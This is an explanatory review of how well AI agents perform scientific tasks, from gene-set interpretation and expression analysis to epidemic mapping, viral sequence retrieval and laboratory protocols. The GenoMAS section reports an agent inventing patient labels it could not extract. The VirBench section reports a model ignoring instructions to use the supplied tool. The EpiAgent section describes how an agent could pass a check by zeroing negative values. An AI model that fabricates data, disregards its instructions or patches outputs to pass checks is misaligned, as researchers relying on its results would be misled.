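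Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, compared a rank-based program with a correctly working overlap test on simulated data in which they knew which gene sets had changed. The two methods had similar precision, the share of reported sets that had changed. The rank-based program had 64% higher recall, the share of changed sets that a method found.

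They also found faults in established software. The widely used package clusterProfiler discards background genes that belong to no known set, even when the user has supplied the right list, and this hides real findings. It also leaves sets with no overlap out of the count of tests, which makes the corrected p-values too small and adds false findings. An agent that calls a deterministic tool avoids many coding mistakes of its own, but its results are still affected by faults in the tool.

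### How GeneAgent checks itself

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built a system that writes explanations and no analysis code. Its self-verification works as follows:

1. Generation. GPT-4 receives the gene names, separated by commas, and returns a process name and several paragraphs about what the genes do.
2. Claim extraction. The agent turns the process name into statements it can check, such as that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes are involved in a particular kind of signalling.
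3. Database queries. It takes the gene symbols from each claim and sends them to some of 18 databases through four web services. Two of the services, g:Profiler and Enrichr, run enrichment tests and return their top five terms. The other two return facts about individual genes, such as the diseases and protein complexes they belong to.
4. Verdicts. The model reads what came back and marks the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, with the evidence in a report.
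5. Modification. The agent keeps or revises the process name and adjusts the paragraphs to fit. It then extracts claims from the revised paragraphs and repeats the queries and verdicts, so the name gets a second check.
6. Summary. Using the second report, it writes the final name and explanation.

The databases supply outside evidence, but the verifier still relies on a language model to judge whether that evidence supports the claim.

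Testing such a system is awkward because the databases may contain the answers. If a test set comes from Gene Ontology (GO), a catalogue of gene functions, g:Profiler can look it up in GO and return the set's exact name. Wang and colleagues therefore switched off g:Profiler for the GO sets and, for sets from the Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB), blocked the matching collection in Enrichr.

Masking removes the exact entry, but much of the same knowledge remains elsewhere. One MSigDB set has the reference name "Peroxisome", after a cell compartment. With the MSigDB collection blocked, g:Profiler could still return "Protein localization to peroxisome", and GeneAgent answered "Peroxisome protein". This is a fair test of everyday use, where related entries usually exist, but it provides little evidence about performance on genes that no database has grouped before.

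### The gains over GPT-4

The main test used 1,106 gene sets with known names: 1,000 from GO, 50 from NeST (a map of protein systems in cancer) and 56 from MSigDB. Wang and colleagues compared GeneAgent with the same GPT-4 model without self-verification.

One metric, ROUGE-L, measures how many words two names share in the same order. For a set called "Protein nuclear transport", GeneAgent answered "Nucleocytoplasmic transport". The names share one word, which is a third of the reference and half of the answer, so the score is 0.4 if both fractions count equally. A biologist would rate that answer much higher. On the MSigDB sets, average ROUGE-L rose from 0.239 to 0.310, a relative gain of 30%, but the names average three words, so one more matching word changes a name's score a lot.

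Semantic similarity handles synonyms better. A model trained on biomedical literature converts each name into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A score of 1 indicates identical meaning.

| Source of the sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 | GeneAgent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.016 |
| NeST | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.053 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.014 |

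The improvement over all sets is statistically significant (p = 0.00003), mainly because there are so many sets. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 to 0.18, and the gain on GO is about a tenth of that, which a user would seldom notice in a single answer.

GeneAgent's more useful gain over GPT-4 is at the top of the similarity range, which the averages don't show. It produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9, against 104 for GPT-4, and names at that level usually differ from the reference by a word or so. Names scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 tend to be too broad. For 303 of 402 GO sets in that range, the name was closer to a parent category than to the reference itself. GeneAgent's scores were also more spread out than GPT-4's on the GO and MSigDB sets, which suggests that checking made some names worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the verifier sometimes rejected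 an accurate name because its databases lacked the evidence, and sometimes endorsed a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database.

Another test provides weaker evidence than its scores suggest. GPT-4 had to list enriched terms for the MSigDB sets, and its terms were compared with significant results from g:Profiler. When GPT-4 could read GeneAgent's verification reports, 80.7% of its terms matched, compared with 56.0% when it had no gene descriptions. But g:Profiler was one of the services GeneAgent could query for those sets, so the reports may have contained the terms that counted as correct.

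All these comparisons are out of date because they rely on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, trained on data up to September 2021. Wang and colleagues tested no other base model, so their results don't show how much database checking would improve a model from 2026. A newer model may make fewer errors for the databases to correct, and its training data may also have included the test sets.

### What a supported claim establishes

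Across the 1,106 sets, GeneAgent extracted 15,903 claims and obtained a verification report for 99.6% of them. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted. For the other 7%, the report contained no clear decision. In 794 sets, at least one claim was not fully supported, and GeneAgent revised its answer in 703 of these.

Annotators reviewed GeneAgent's verdicts on 132 claims from ten randomly chosen NeST sets and judged 122 of them (92%) correct. They counted a verdict as correct if it followed from the evidence in GeneAgent's own report, so the 92% measures how well the model read what it retrieved. An incomplete database entry could lead to a "correct" verdict on a false claim. NIH (2025) presented the result as confirmation that the system minimises hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce fluently, which is a broader claim than the review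 tested. The sample was also small, and unusual in that GeneAgent had refuted 21% of its claims, compared with 8% overall.

Even a perfect verifier would not correct errors in the statistics. In the invented example, any good database will confirm that the five genes belong to the pathway. The error is inferring that five is a surprising number. GeneAgent receives only the selected genes, so it has no way to account for the experiment having measured 8,000 genes rather than 20,000. To check a process name, it relies mostly on g:Profiler and Enrichr, which run their own enrichment tests. Without the list of measured genes, those tests could repeat the original mistake, and GeneAgent would receive the result as support for the claim.

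The same holds for errors earlier in the analysis. If a script swaps the patients and the controls, the list still contains the same genes, and every statement about their functions stays true. GeneAgent also accepts the gene list as given. Its developers note in the preprint *GeneAgent* (2024) that they did not try to remove genes that fit poorly with the rest.

Database checking favours what curators have already recorded. A claim about a well-studied cancer gene will have support in several databases, while a true claim about an obscure gene may have none. This matters because researchers often use language models for gene lists that ordinary enrichment analysis cannot explain.

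Wang and colleagues take the opposite view of novelty, arguing that a model checking itself against its own memory is overconfident and may miss new insights because it does not re-examine its first answer. In their design, databases on individual genes complement the pathway collections and can reveal a shared function that no pathway entry lists. This argument is reasonable because evidence on individual genes can support a claim.

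The evidence comes from seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, with 19 to 49 genes each. Two experts, who did not know which system had written each answer, judged GeneAgent's answers more relevant and comprehensive than GPT-4's. In one set, GeneAgent correctly assigned the gene *Ndufa10* to the respiratory chain, while GPT-4 had left it out. In another, both systems failed. GeneAgent's label, "Cytosolic ribosome," covered only 13 of the 49 genes and missed those of the mitochondrial ribosome.

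Although the paper calls these sets novel, an enrichment analysis had already matched the genes in each one to a pathway in KEGG, a public pathway database. The KEGG name served as the reference answer, and GeneAgent could query KEGG through both g:Profiler and Enrichr. Wang and colleagues describe masking only for GO and MSigDB. The two perfect matches, "Rap1 signaling pathway" and "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", are KEGG titles. The experts' preference is therefore good evidence that GeneAgent writes a more useful explanation of a known pathway, but it doesn't show how GeneAgent performs in the harder case of a set without a recorded name.

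### Agents that write the expression analysis

GeneAgent takes its gene list as given, but an agent can make many more mistakes in the analysis that produces such a list. *GenoTEX* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for that earlier analysis. In each of its 1,384 problems, an agent must identify the genes associated with a trait, usually after accounting for another factor such as age or a second disease. The agent starts from more than 900 public datasets and has to choose suitable ones, clean the gene measurements, extract each patient's trait from free-text notes and fit a regression.

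Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such questions have no independent ground truth. Nine trained bioinformaticians wrote the reference analyses over 20 weeks, following shared guidelines. For each trait, two of them worked independently, and an experienced researcher picked the better version and refined it. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts who used one particular pipeline.

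F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's genes that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference genes that the agent found). The experts' two versions had an average F1 of about 71% against the final answer. That answer was usually based on one of the two versions, so agreement between experts working independently may be lower.

*GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a team in which separate agents write the code, review it and advise on biology. The programming agents follow written guidelines but can skip a step or return to an earlier one, restoring the data as it was at that point. A 2026 revision adds results for Claude Code, a general coding agent, with a newer model. In the table, an analysis "ran" if its code finished without errors and saved a result in the right place, whatever the result was.

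| System | Model | Analyses that ran | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenoMAS | Three models from different companies | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| GenoMAS | Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 53.0% |
| GenoAgent, the GenoTEX baseline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 43.6% |
| Biomni, a general biomedical agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 47.3% |

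In the two Claude Code rows, about seven runs in eight failed visibly with the older model. Almost every run with the newer model delivered a gene list, but F1 stayed below 50%. Failed runs count as zero, so dividing F1 by the share of runs that finished gives the average for finished analyses, which is about 70% with the older model and 48% with the newer. The older model probably finished only the easier problems, so the newer one may not be worse at analysis. But its users see far fewer failed runs and instead get gene lists that differ considerably from the experts' lists, with no error to alert them.

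Liu and colleagues conclude that better models mostly solve the problem of getting code to run, but that GenoMAS's structure still improves accuracy. The second conclusion is less certain because they did not run GenoMAS on Sonnet 5, and because the same group wrote the benchmark, its guidelines and the winning system.

In their tests of the code reviewer, review improved the results as well as helping more analyses finish. Without a reviewer, 56% of analyses ran and F1 was 25%. One round of review raised these to 92% and 47%, and the full system, which allows further rounds, reached 99% and 60%. F1 also rose among finished analyses alone, from about 44% to 51% and then 61%. This reviewer also compares the code with the instructions, which a simple repair module does not do. In the earlier GenoTEX experiments, by contrast, rounds after the first added little, and the reviewer's feedback was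 often inconsistent and contained technical errors.

Most of the remaining error arises before the statistical analysis. When Liu and colleagues gave GenoMAS data that experts had already cleaned, F1 reached 95%. They then removed the correction for batch effects (differences caused by processing samples at different times). Every analysis still ran, but F1 fell to 70%, which shows the missing-background problem on a benchmark.

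Extracting patients' traits is the weakest step. Liu and colleagues score a cleaned table by multiplying together its overlap with the experts' columns, its overlap with their samples, and the correlation between the shared values. GenoMAS scored 91% on gene measurements and 33% on clinical traits.

Biomni got the trait wrong in one dataset, which contains 54 liver samples from a study of portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver). Of these, 14 came from healthy livers, 18 from patients with a non-cirrhotic form of the disease and 22 from patients with cirrhosis, its most common cause. Biomni labelled the cirrhosis patients as controls, so it compared 18 cases with 36 controls, while the benchmark has 40 cases and 14 controls. In another version, it dropped the 22 cirrhosis samples. Either table would pass a format check, and a later database search would return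 accurate descriptions of whatever genes the analysis produced.

Discovera leaves more of the computation to existing software. *Gene Set Function Discovery with LLM-Based Agents and Knowledge Retrieval* (Veizaga, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines a language model with established bioinformatics pipelines and literature search, and demonstrates it on endometrial carcinoma, a cancer of the womb lining. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but testing on one disease isn't enough to establish how often the explanations are wrong. A good score on one run also doesn't guarantee that the next run will find the same genes. According to *SCTA* (2026), a paper on finding target genes in single-cell data, none of the earlier single-cell agents it reviews had been evaluated for whether their target genes stay stable when the analysis is repeated.

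GenoMAS made errors of judgement like Biomni's, even though its cleaning steps almost always ran to completion. In some runs, it labelled patients with controlled blood pressure as healthy and those with uncontrolled blood pressure as ill, although all of them had hypertension. In others, it took a trait from a study of a different condition. In rare cases, it made up labels it could not extract. Liu and colleagues propose checking that the cases and controls are valid and that the study concerns the right disease, and blocking synthetic labels outright.

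## Epidemic mapping and outbreak analysis: demonstrations and retrieval tests

In gene-set analysis, a wrong background list changes the answer without stopping the program. A wrong denominator, the number of people among whom the cases occurred, can do the same to an epidemic map. Language models can write code that draws a good-looking map or runs an epidemic simulation. Most published evaluations measure how well they do that, and few test whether the map or simulation answers the health question it was made to address.

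### What the mapping demonstrations scored

Lin and Tseng wrote prompts for dengue maps of Taiwan that specified the topic, data sources, aim of the analysis and specific requirements. They also tested the models on maps of earthquake intensity. ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and a small open model called Nxcode-CQ-7B-orpo produced precise maps efficiently. Lin and Tseng conclude that the generated code saves time and labour and can support public health decisions.

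The study's criteria of accuracy, efficiency and clarity suit earthquake maps, because an intensity map shows a physical measurement at each place. A dengue map also depends on how many people live in each district, how many of the sick see a doctor, and whether the program places a case where the patient lives or where the infection happened. The study's abstract mentions no check on how the program handled these factors. A detailed prompt also specifies some of these decisions in advance, so the study largely tested the ability to carry out a specification.

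*Autonomous GIS* (Li and Ning, 2023) describes LLM-Geo, a prototype that used GPT-4 to do the work of a geographic information system, the software that combines and maps spatial data. GPT-4 first drew up a graph of the data and operations needed, then wrote a Python function for each operation and joined the functions into one program, which LLM-Geo ran. In one of the three case studies, the task was to map the COVID-19 death rate in each county of the contiguous United States up to the end of 2020 and to plot that rate against the share of residents aged 65 or over.

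"Death rate" here meant deaths divided by reported cases, a ratio that depends heavily on testing. If two counties each had 10 deaths, but one detected 200 cases through testing and the other 1,000, their ratios would be 5% and 1%, even if the disease was equally deadly in both. The user defined the ratio in the prompt, so LLM-Geo did what it was asked to do.

Li and Ning report checking the other two case studies by hand and finding the results correct. They report no such check for the COVID-19 map, although their abstract calls the results of all three accurate. Checking the arithmetic would not have shown whether deaths per reported case was a sensible measure of risk.

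LLM-Geo had no way to review, test or debug the code it wrote, which Li and Ning listed as a limitation. The case studies succeeded about 80% of the time, and most failures came from faulty code, since one bad statement could crash the whole program. Li and Ning suggested sending the error messages back to the model, as later agents do.

That would help with crashes, but the prompt also had to guard against mistakes that may not cause one. It included reminders for GPT-4 to convert all layers to the same map projection and to turn the columns that link two tables into text without leading zeros. California's county codes, for example, all start with 06, and a program that reads them as numbers drops the zero. If the other table keeps it, the codes no longer match, and California can disappear from an otherwise complete map.

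### Counts, rates and small towns

Suppose an agent receives dengue records for three invented places.

| Place | Cases | Residents | Cases per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City district | 200 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 17 to 23 |
| Rural district | 50 | 50,000 | 100 | 74 to 132 |
| Small town | 2 | 800 | 250 | 30 to 903 |

An agent asked for "a dengue map" has to choose between mapping counts and mapping rates. The city district looks four times as bad as the rural one on a map of counts, but the rural district looks five times as bad as the city on a map of rates. Both maps can be correct. A health department can use counts to see where most of the patients are, and therefore where it needs hospital beds, and rates to see where a resident runs the greater risk.

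Rates are unstable in small populations. The town has the highest rate in the table, but one case fewer would lower it to 125 per 100,000 and one more would raise it to 375. The interval assumes that cases occur independently at a steady rate. Under that assumption, two observed cases are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing those limits by 800 residents gives roughly 30 to 900 per 100,000, a range that includes the rural district's rate. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because dengue cases cluster and one infected mosquito may have bitten both patients.

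A map's colour classes can exaggerate chance differences between counties. The prompt for LLM-Geo's COVID-19 map asked for quantiles, which put about the same number of counties in each class. Small counties have the most erratic rates, so many of them end up in the darkest and lightest classes by chance alone. Li and Ning found that without such instructions, the system often chose different settings for the same request.

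A common remedy is to pull each rate towards the regional average, most strongly where the population is small. The adjusted rate is

(cases + a) / (residents + b),

where a/b is the regional average and b sets how strongly it pulls. If the average is 50 per 100,000 and b is 4,000, then a is 2. The town's rate falls from 250 to 83 and the rural district's only from 100 to 96, so the rural district now ranks first. With b at 1,000, the town stays ahead at 139. Someone who uses the map to decide where to spray for mosquitoes needs to know who chose b, and neither demonstration scored a choice of this kind.

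### Three ways to constrain a modelling agent

In a simulation, the agent may also choose how the disease works. The standard SEIR model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). The numbers change according to four equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the transmission rate, σ the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ the recovery rate. An agent can leave out a state, connect two states wrongly or choose a bad value for β, and the program will still produce a smooth curve. EpidemIQs, EpiAgent and the Epydemix Agent Framework differ in how much of the model the agent writes.

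**EpidemIQs**, which turns a prompt into a finished manuscript, leaves the most decisions to its agents. It models disease on a network of contacts and comes with a simulator, but the agents write the code that builds the network and sets the parameters. They can also write a new simulator if the supplied one does not fit.

Samaei and Sahneh ran five questions 20 times each, and all 100 runs produced a complete manuscript. Human experts counted a run as successful if its conclusion was correct and the simulations supported it. The average success rate was 79%, so about one in five manuscripts had a wrong or unsupported conclusion. Success was about 90% on the two questions that the developers had used while building the system, but 65% on a question about contacts that change over time, which the supplied simulator could not handle.

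In one run on that question, an agent wrote its own simulator and updated people's states in the wrong order. The first patients recovered too early, so the simulated outbreak was too small. A second agent noticed that the result disagreed with the theory, but it attributed this to the changing contacts, which was plausible, and missed the error. Samaei and Sahneh classify about 60% of the failures as errors of logic or method and about 30% as convenient but false assumptions.

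One of the reported successes also seems to contain a mistake. EpidemIQs had to calculate what share of the population needs a vaccine if only people with exactly ten contacts receive it. The disease has a reproduction number of 4, and people have three contacts on average. EpidemIQs answered 11.25%, which Samaei and Sahneh present as correct, but the usual calculation gives 10%. The chance that an infection reaches a given person is proportional to that person's contacts, and someone with ten contacts can pass it on to nine others. Vaccinating a share f of the population therefore lowers the reproduction number by f × 10 × 9 / 3, or 30f, and 4 − 30f equals 1 when f is 10%. The answer of 11.25% comes from ignoring that vaccinated people also drop out of everybody else's contacts. The higher figure is on the safe side, and simulations well above and well below the vaccination threshold would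 be consistent with either number.

Samaei and Sahneh also compared human reviewers with a model judge. GPT-4o gave the manuscripts an average of 9.04 out of 10, while four doctoral students and a faculty member gave a sample of them 7.98. The gap was wider for a simpler system, a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools, whose papers received about 8 from the judge and about 5 from the reviewers. Only 22% of that agent's runs succeeded. The reviewers could open the scripts and output files, whereas the judge was given only the text.

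EpiAgent, described in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026), must draw an epidemic model as a flow graph before it writes any code. Each health state is a node and each permitted move is an arrow, as in S → E → I → R, with another arrow from I to D for deaths. EpiAgent rejects graphs that break fixed rules on states and moves. A language model then checks whether the graph fits the scenario, for example whether recovered people can become susceptible again if immunity fades.

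Once the graph passes, the agent writes the simulator inside a fixed code skeleton, and a repair loop with a limited number of retries handles crashes. Further checks look for negative numbers of people, unexplained changes in total population, and cumulative deaths that go down. An agent could easily pass the first check by replacing every negative number with zero. Datta and colleagues avoid such patches and treat a negative value as a sign that the model's structure needs revision.

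In tests without the graph check, incorrect graphs led to incorrect projections in over 87% of cases. Some still produced projections that looked right, because flexible parameters made up for a missing mechanism. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a graph's structure is sound. Letting the transmission and recovery rates vary over time cut EpiAgent's average error at national level by about 80%, but this flexibility can also hide a missing arrow in the graph.

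The main evaluation of EpiAgent used six COVID-19 scenarios from a modelling hub that informs US policy, combining three vaccination policies with two levels of immune escape (a variant's ability to infect people who already have immunity). EpiAgent projected fewer infections with wider vaccination and more with greater escape. Any sound model would show the same pattern, so the test can expose gross mistakes but is weak evidence that the effect sizes are right. Language models also perform many of the checks, and they can make the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

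**The Epydemix Agent Framework** normally has the agent fill in a settings file for a tested library instead of writing simulation code. The framework checks that file against a registry that lists every parameter with its unit, default value and permitted range. Gozzi and colleagues add a written contract that the agent reads first. It explains the commands, gives worked examples, lists known failures with their corrections, and shows how to translate a description of a disease into states and transitions.

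Written instructions help where a range check may not. In the Italian vaccination study, the agent had to turn a reproduction number of 2.5 into a transmission rate. The library multiplies that rate by a table of contacts between age groups, whose overall strength, ρ, is about 13.9. With an infectious period of five days, γ is 0.2 per day, so

β = R₀γ/ρ = 2.5 × 0.2 / 13.9 ≈ 0.036.

An agent that ignored the contact table would set β to 0.5, giving the simulated virus a reproduction number of about 35. All four runs avoided this mistake, but the prompt had specifically warned against it. The contract also contained guidance on a second possible mistake, which was to use the library's built-in figure for the share of people infected. That figure does not apply when a vaccine only lowers each recipient's risk, and all four runs calculated this share another way.

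The larger evaluation covered five modelling tasks. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 did each task five times with the framework and five times by writing code for the library directly, for a total of 50 sessions. Gozzi and colleagues measured time, turns, output and cost. Calibrating a model and then projecting forward cost about half as much with the framework as without it.

For a comparison of 18 school-closing dates, it cost 1.8 times as much because it stored each date as a separate run with its own settings and random seed. Agents that wrote their own code used a single loop and kept the full results in only three of five sessions. For a researcher who wants to rerun one of the 18 dates, the separate runs would be worth the extra cost.

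None of these measures concerns correctness. Gozzi and colleagues write that the framework lets an agent operate the library reliably, but their results mainly show that the work takes fewer resources on most tasks and is easier to inspect. In the vaccination study, agents with and without the framework reached similar conclusions. Gozzi and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that would measure correctness.

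| System | What limits the code | What the agent still decides | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpidemIQs | A supplied simulator, which the agent may replace | Network, states, parameters and any new code | 79% of 100 runs reached a correct, supported conclusion |
| EpiAgent | A checked flow graph, a fixed skeleton and rules on the output | The graph, the equations and how parameters vary | Scenarios in the expected order, with a reasonable fit to past data |
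| Epydemix Agent Framework | A tested library and validated settings | The scenario, its settings, and code for cases the file cannot express | Lower cost on most tasks, with correctness not scored |

These results cannot be used to rank the three systems. Only EpidemIQs has a success rate judged by experts, so its failures are the best documented. The argument for tighter constraints rests mainly on where it failed. It did worst on the question for which it lacked a suitable tool, although Samaei and Sahneh did not consider that question the hardest.

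### A small test on health survey data

Much of epidemiology is the statistical analysis of data that others collected. In *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of work to an agent called Data Analysis Crow, asking it to use simulated data to examine how birthweight relates to adult body mass index and how income relates to mental health. They tried each question with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4.

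Only the two GPT-4.1 analyses finished. Both Claude runs stopped early because the connection to the model crashed, which reveals little about the model's grasp of statistics. Errors that don't stop a run are more informative. In the birthweight study, GPT-4.1 excluded people shorter than 1.2 metres when the cut-off should have been 1 metre, and Claude left some implausible values in the data.

In the income study, both models found the column for sex and assumed which code meant men and which meant women. A wrong guess would swap the results for men and women in any analysis that reports them separately, though it would not change the effect of income in an analysis that only adjusts for sex.

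Bann and colleagues had built a difference between the sexes into the birthweight data. In a separate trial, they asked several models to write a whole paper on the subject. ChatGPT's o3 model found that the association ran in opposite directions in men and women, although the prompt had asked only for an adjustment. Four analyses with 2025 models are too few to estimate an error rate, and Bann and colleagues offer them as illustrations. They call the output impressive but conclude that code review remains essential.

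### Retrieving the right virus sequences

The most thorough test in this area covers data retrieval, the step before the analysis. Researchers who study an outbreak often start with virus genomes from NCBI Virus, a portal run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Its website lets them filter records by host, place, date, length and many other attributes. The APIs offer only some of these filters, so an agent has to combine several sources, download the records in batches and apply the remaining filters in its own code.

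*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark of how well agents retrieve viral sequences. Its 120 queries cover 40 pathogens, and 58 came from a laboratory team that uses them to develop diagnostic tests. Each query applies between one and nine filters, with a median of six. The researchers ran every query by hand on the website and recorded the number of matching sequences, which ranged from 0 to 3,226. Almost all the queries include a latest release date so that new submissions do not change the answer.

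Each agent received a query in ordinary language and had to return the number of sequences. The Claude and GPT models could search the web and run Python for up to 25 turns. Every agent tried each query three times, and only exact matches counted as correct. The researchers then repeated the test and told the agents to use gget virus, a deterministic tool the researchers had written for the purpose.

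| Agent | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with gget virus | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% | 91% |
| Biomni (with Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% | 97% |

Without the tool, agents often returned too few sequences because they stopped partway through a long download. One of the interfaces delivers at most 1,000 records at a time, and the portal holds more than 1.5 million for influenza A. Agents returned too many sequences when they applied a filter wrongly. Accuracy dropped sharply once a query had more than three or four filters.

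Some queries also required knowledge of how people fill in the records. One query was for influenza A sequences from Korea, and three sequences matched. Their location field is empty and their region is given only as "Asia", but the virus name includes "Korea". The website also searches the name, so a person using it finds all three without noticing the missing location.

*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an essay by one of the VirBench researchers, published by Anthropic, traces the consequences of one query. The query asked for Ebola virus sequences from people in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number of sequences was 266, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts with the same prompt.

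Her colleagues then built a family tree from each set of sequences and estimated when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which indicates when an outbreak began. The manually retrieved set gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the two smallest sets gave an implausible date of 1922. The set of 106, which contained no sequences from Guinea, gave April 2014.

This is the silent error of the three, because a reader might accept April as the date. Someone who knew the outbreak would catch it, since the World Health Organization had already reported Ebola in Guinea in March, but nothing would prompt an agent to stop before passing the tree on to the next step.

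The three attempts also led to different results when the team looked for mutations in the virus's surface protein at the sites where two antibody treatments attach. The first set of sequences came close to the manual result, the second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third showed different ones. A researcher who asked whether the treatments would still work could have received three different answers. But Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest agent in the test, so these examples show what a retrieval error can do, not how often a newer model would make one.

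Running a query several times would expose Claude Sonnet 4's errors, because its answers disagree, but it would help much less with GPT-5.5, the best model. VirBench scores stability as 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of three answers to the same query, so three identical answers score 1 even if they are all wrong. GPT-5.5 had a stability of 1.00 and an accuracy of 91.3%, so when it was wrong, it usually gave the same or nearly the same wrong answer each time.

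### How much the tool's success establishes

gget virus does the work that the agents otherwise improvised. It downloads brief descriptions of the records first and applies whatever filters the server supports. It then applies the rest itself and fetches full sequences only for the records that pass. If a batch fails, it tries again with a different batch size. It also writes a summary with the exact settings, the filtering statistics and any failed requests, so a reader can see how it arrived at the final number.

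Most of the remaining errors came from how agents used the tool. The most common was incorrectly filtering a result that was already correct. Some agents processed only part of a large file or called the tool with the wrong settings. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool despite being instructed to.

The team that built gget virus also wrote the benchmark and ran the comparison, with computing credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. They designed the tool to behave like the NCBI website and used the website's results as the correct answers. The high scores therefore show that the tool copies the website well. If a record gives the wrong country, both will return the same wrong result. The agents that used the tool also received documentation that the developers had adapted for them. Nasri and colleagues keep the full set of queries private so that it stays out of training data, and outside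 researchers must request access to repeat the test.

VirBench checks how many records an agent finds, not which ones, so an agent that found 266 wrong sequences would pass the Ebola query. The Claude and GPT models had two minutes for each run of their code, which may have cut short some large downloads. The researchers repeated or excluded runs that crashed or gave no readable number. For GPT-5.5, they excluded 16 of 360 runs without the tool and 8 with it. If all of these counted as wrong, its accuracy would still be higher with the tool (about 97%) than without it (about 87%).

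Luebbert thinks models may soon handle messy databases so well that tools like gget virus add almost no benefit. The table partly supports this, since the tool added 76 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 8 for GPT-5.5. But it removed about nine-tenths of the errors for both weak and strong agents, so even the strongest model benefited considerably. Luebbert also argues that a model that doesn't need the tool may still be too slow, expensive or hard to audit for routine work.

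Once an agent has the correct sequences for an outbreak analysis, it must still choose a method to build the phylogenetic tree, analyse the mutations or draw the map. *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, a benchmark for work on pathogen genomes, grades whether an agent runs the right analysis, not just any analysis.

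## Experimental protocols: expert ratings and laboratory trials

A laboratory protocol is harder to check than a sequence database query, because a person can look up the query's correct answer but has to carry out the protocol, which uses up reagents and takes days of work. Most evaluations of protocol-writing agents therefore only compare the protocol with existing text or ask an expert to judge it, and only a few test it in the laboratory.

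### Written steps and robot code

Someone who knows the technique will often notice and correct a missing step or an absurd volume in a written protocol. A liquid-handling robot, which moves measured volumes between tubes and plates, runs its code as written, even if a step is missing or a volume is absurd.

Robot code can go through a self-debugging loop like any other code. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a trial with a vendor's kit for joining pieces of DNA. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote Python for an Opentrons robot and calculated every transfer volume itself. A person tried to run each script, returned the exact error messages to the model, and ran the first version that compiled, unedited. In an automated agent, software would run the scripts and return the errors. The loop stopped when a script compiled, which did not test whether the transfer volumes were correct.

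Robot makers supply simulators that run a script without moving any liquid. According to *PRISM* (2026), earlier systems showed that simulators catch syntax errors, but physical failures still occur. A simulator can track the pipette's position and the volume it should hold, but it does not model the enzymes or cells, so it cannot predict whether the reaction will work.

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give examples of scripts that pass a simulator's checks but still ruin an experiment. One script sets up a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Researchers include a well without sample DNA, the no-template control, to detect contamination. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for that well, it contaminates the control. People make this mistake too. Two of the 11 supposedly correct scripts that Setty and colleagues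 collected from the robot maker's tutorials and protocol library reused tips this way.

A correct script can also fail during the run. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot common in academic laboratories, has no sensor to confirm that liquid entered or left the tip. If the tip is missing or draws up an air bubble, the program still finishes without reporting an error. Machines that monitor the pressure in each pipetting channel cost between $100,000 and $300,000.

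### Scoring protocols as text

*BioPlanner* (2023), an early attempt to score protocols automatically, converted protocols from the public site Protocols.io into pseudocode, a list of steps built from a set of permitted actions. Software can compare two such lists more easily than two differently worded prose descriptions of the same procedure.

*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is much larger in scale. It uses a collection of 26,933 protocols to test ten models on tasks such as answering questions, restoring the order of shuffled steps, finding errors and writing a protocol from key information. The best scores were 70% for answering questions and 52% for restoring the exact order. Models did better on questions about what to do than on questions about quantities.

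The error task comes closest to a reviewer's work. A language model made a small change to a correct protocol, such as altering one number, and each tested model had to decide whether the text contained an error. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%. The published figures imply that about half the examples contained an error, so guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4-turbo was right in 80% of the cases it flagged, but it missed about five errors in six. DeepSeek-R1 found two-thirds of the errors but raised more false alarms. These rates are out of date because newer models have replaced all of those tested, but anyone who uses a model to judge protocols needs to know how many errors that model finds and how often its flags are correct.

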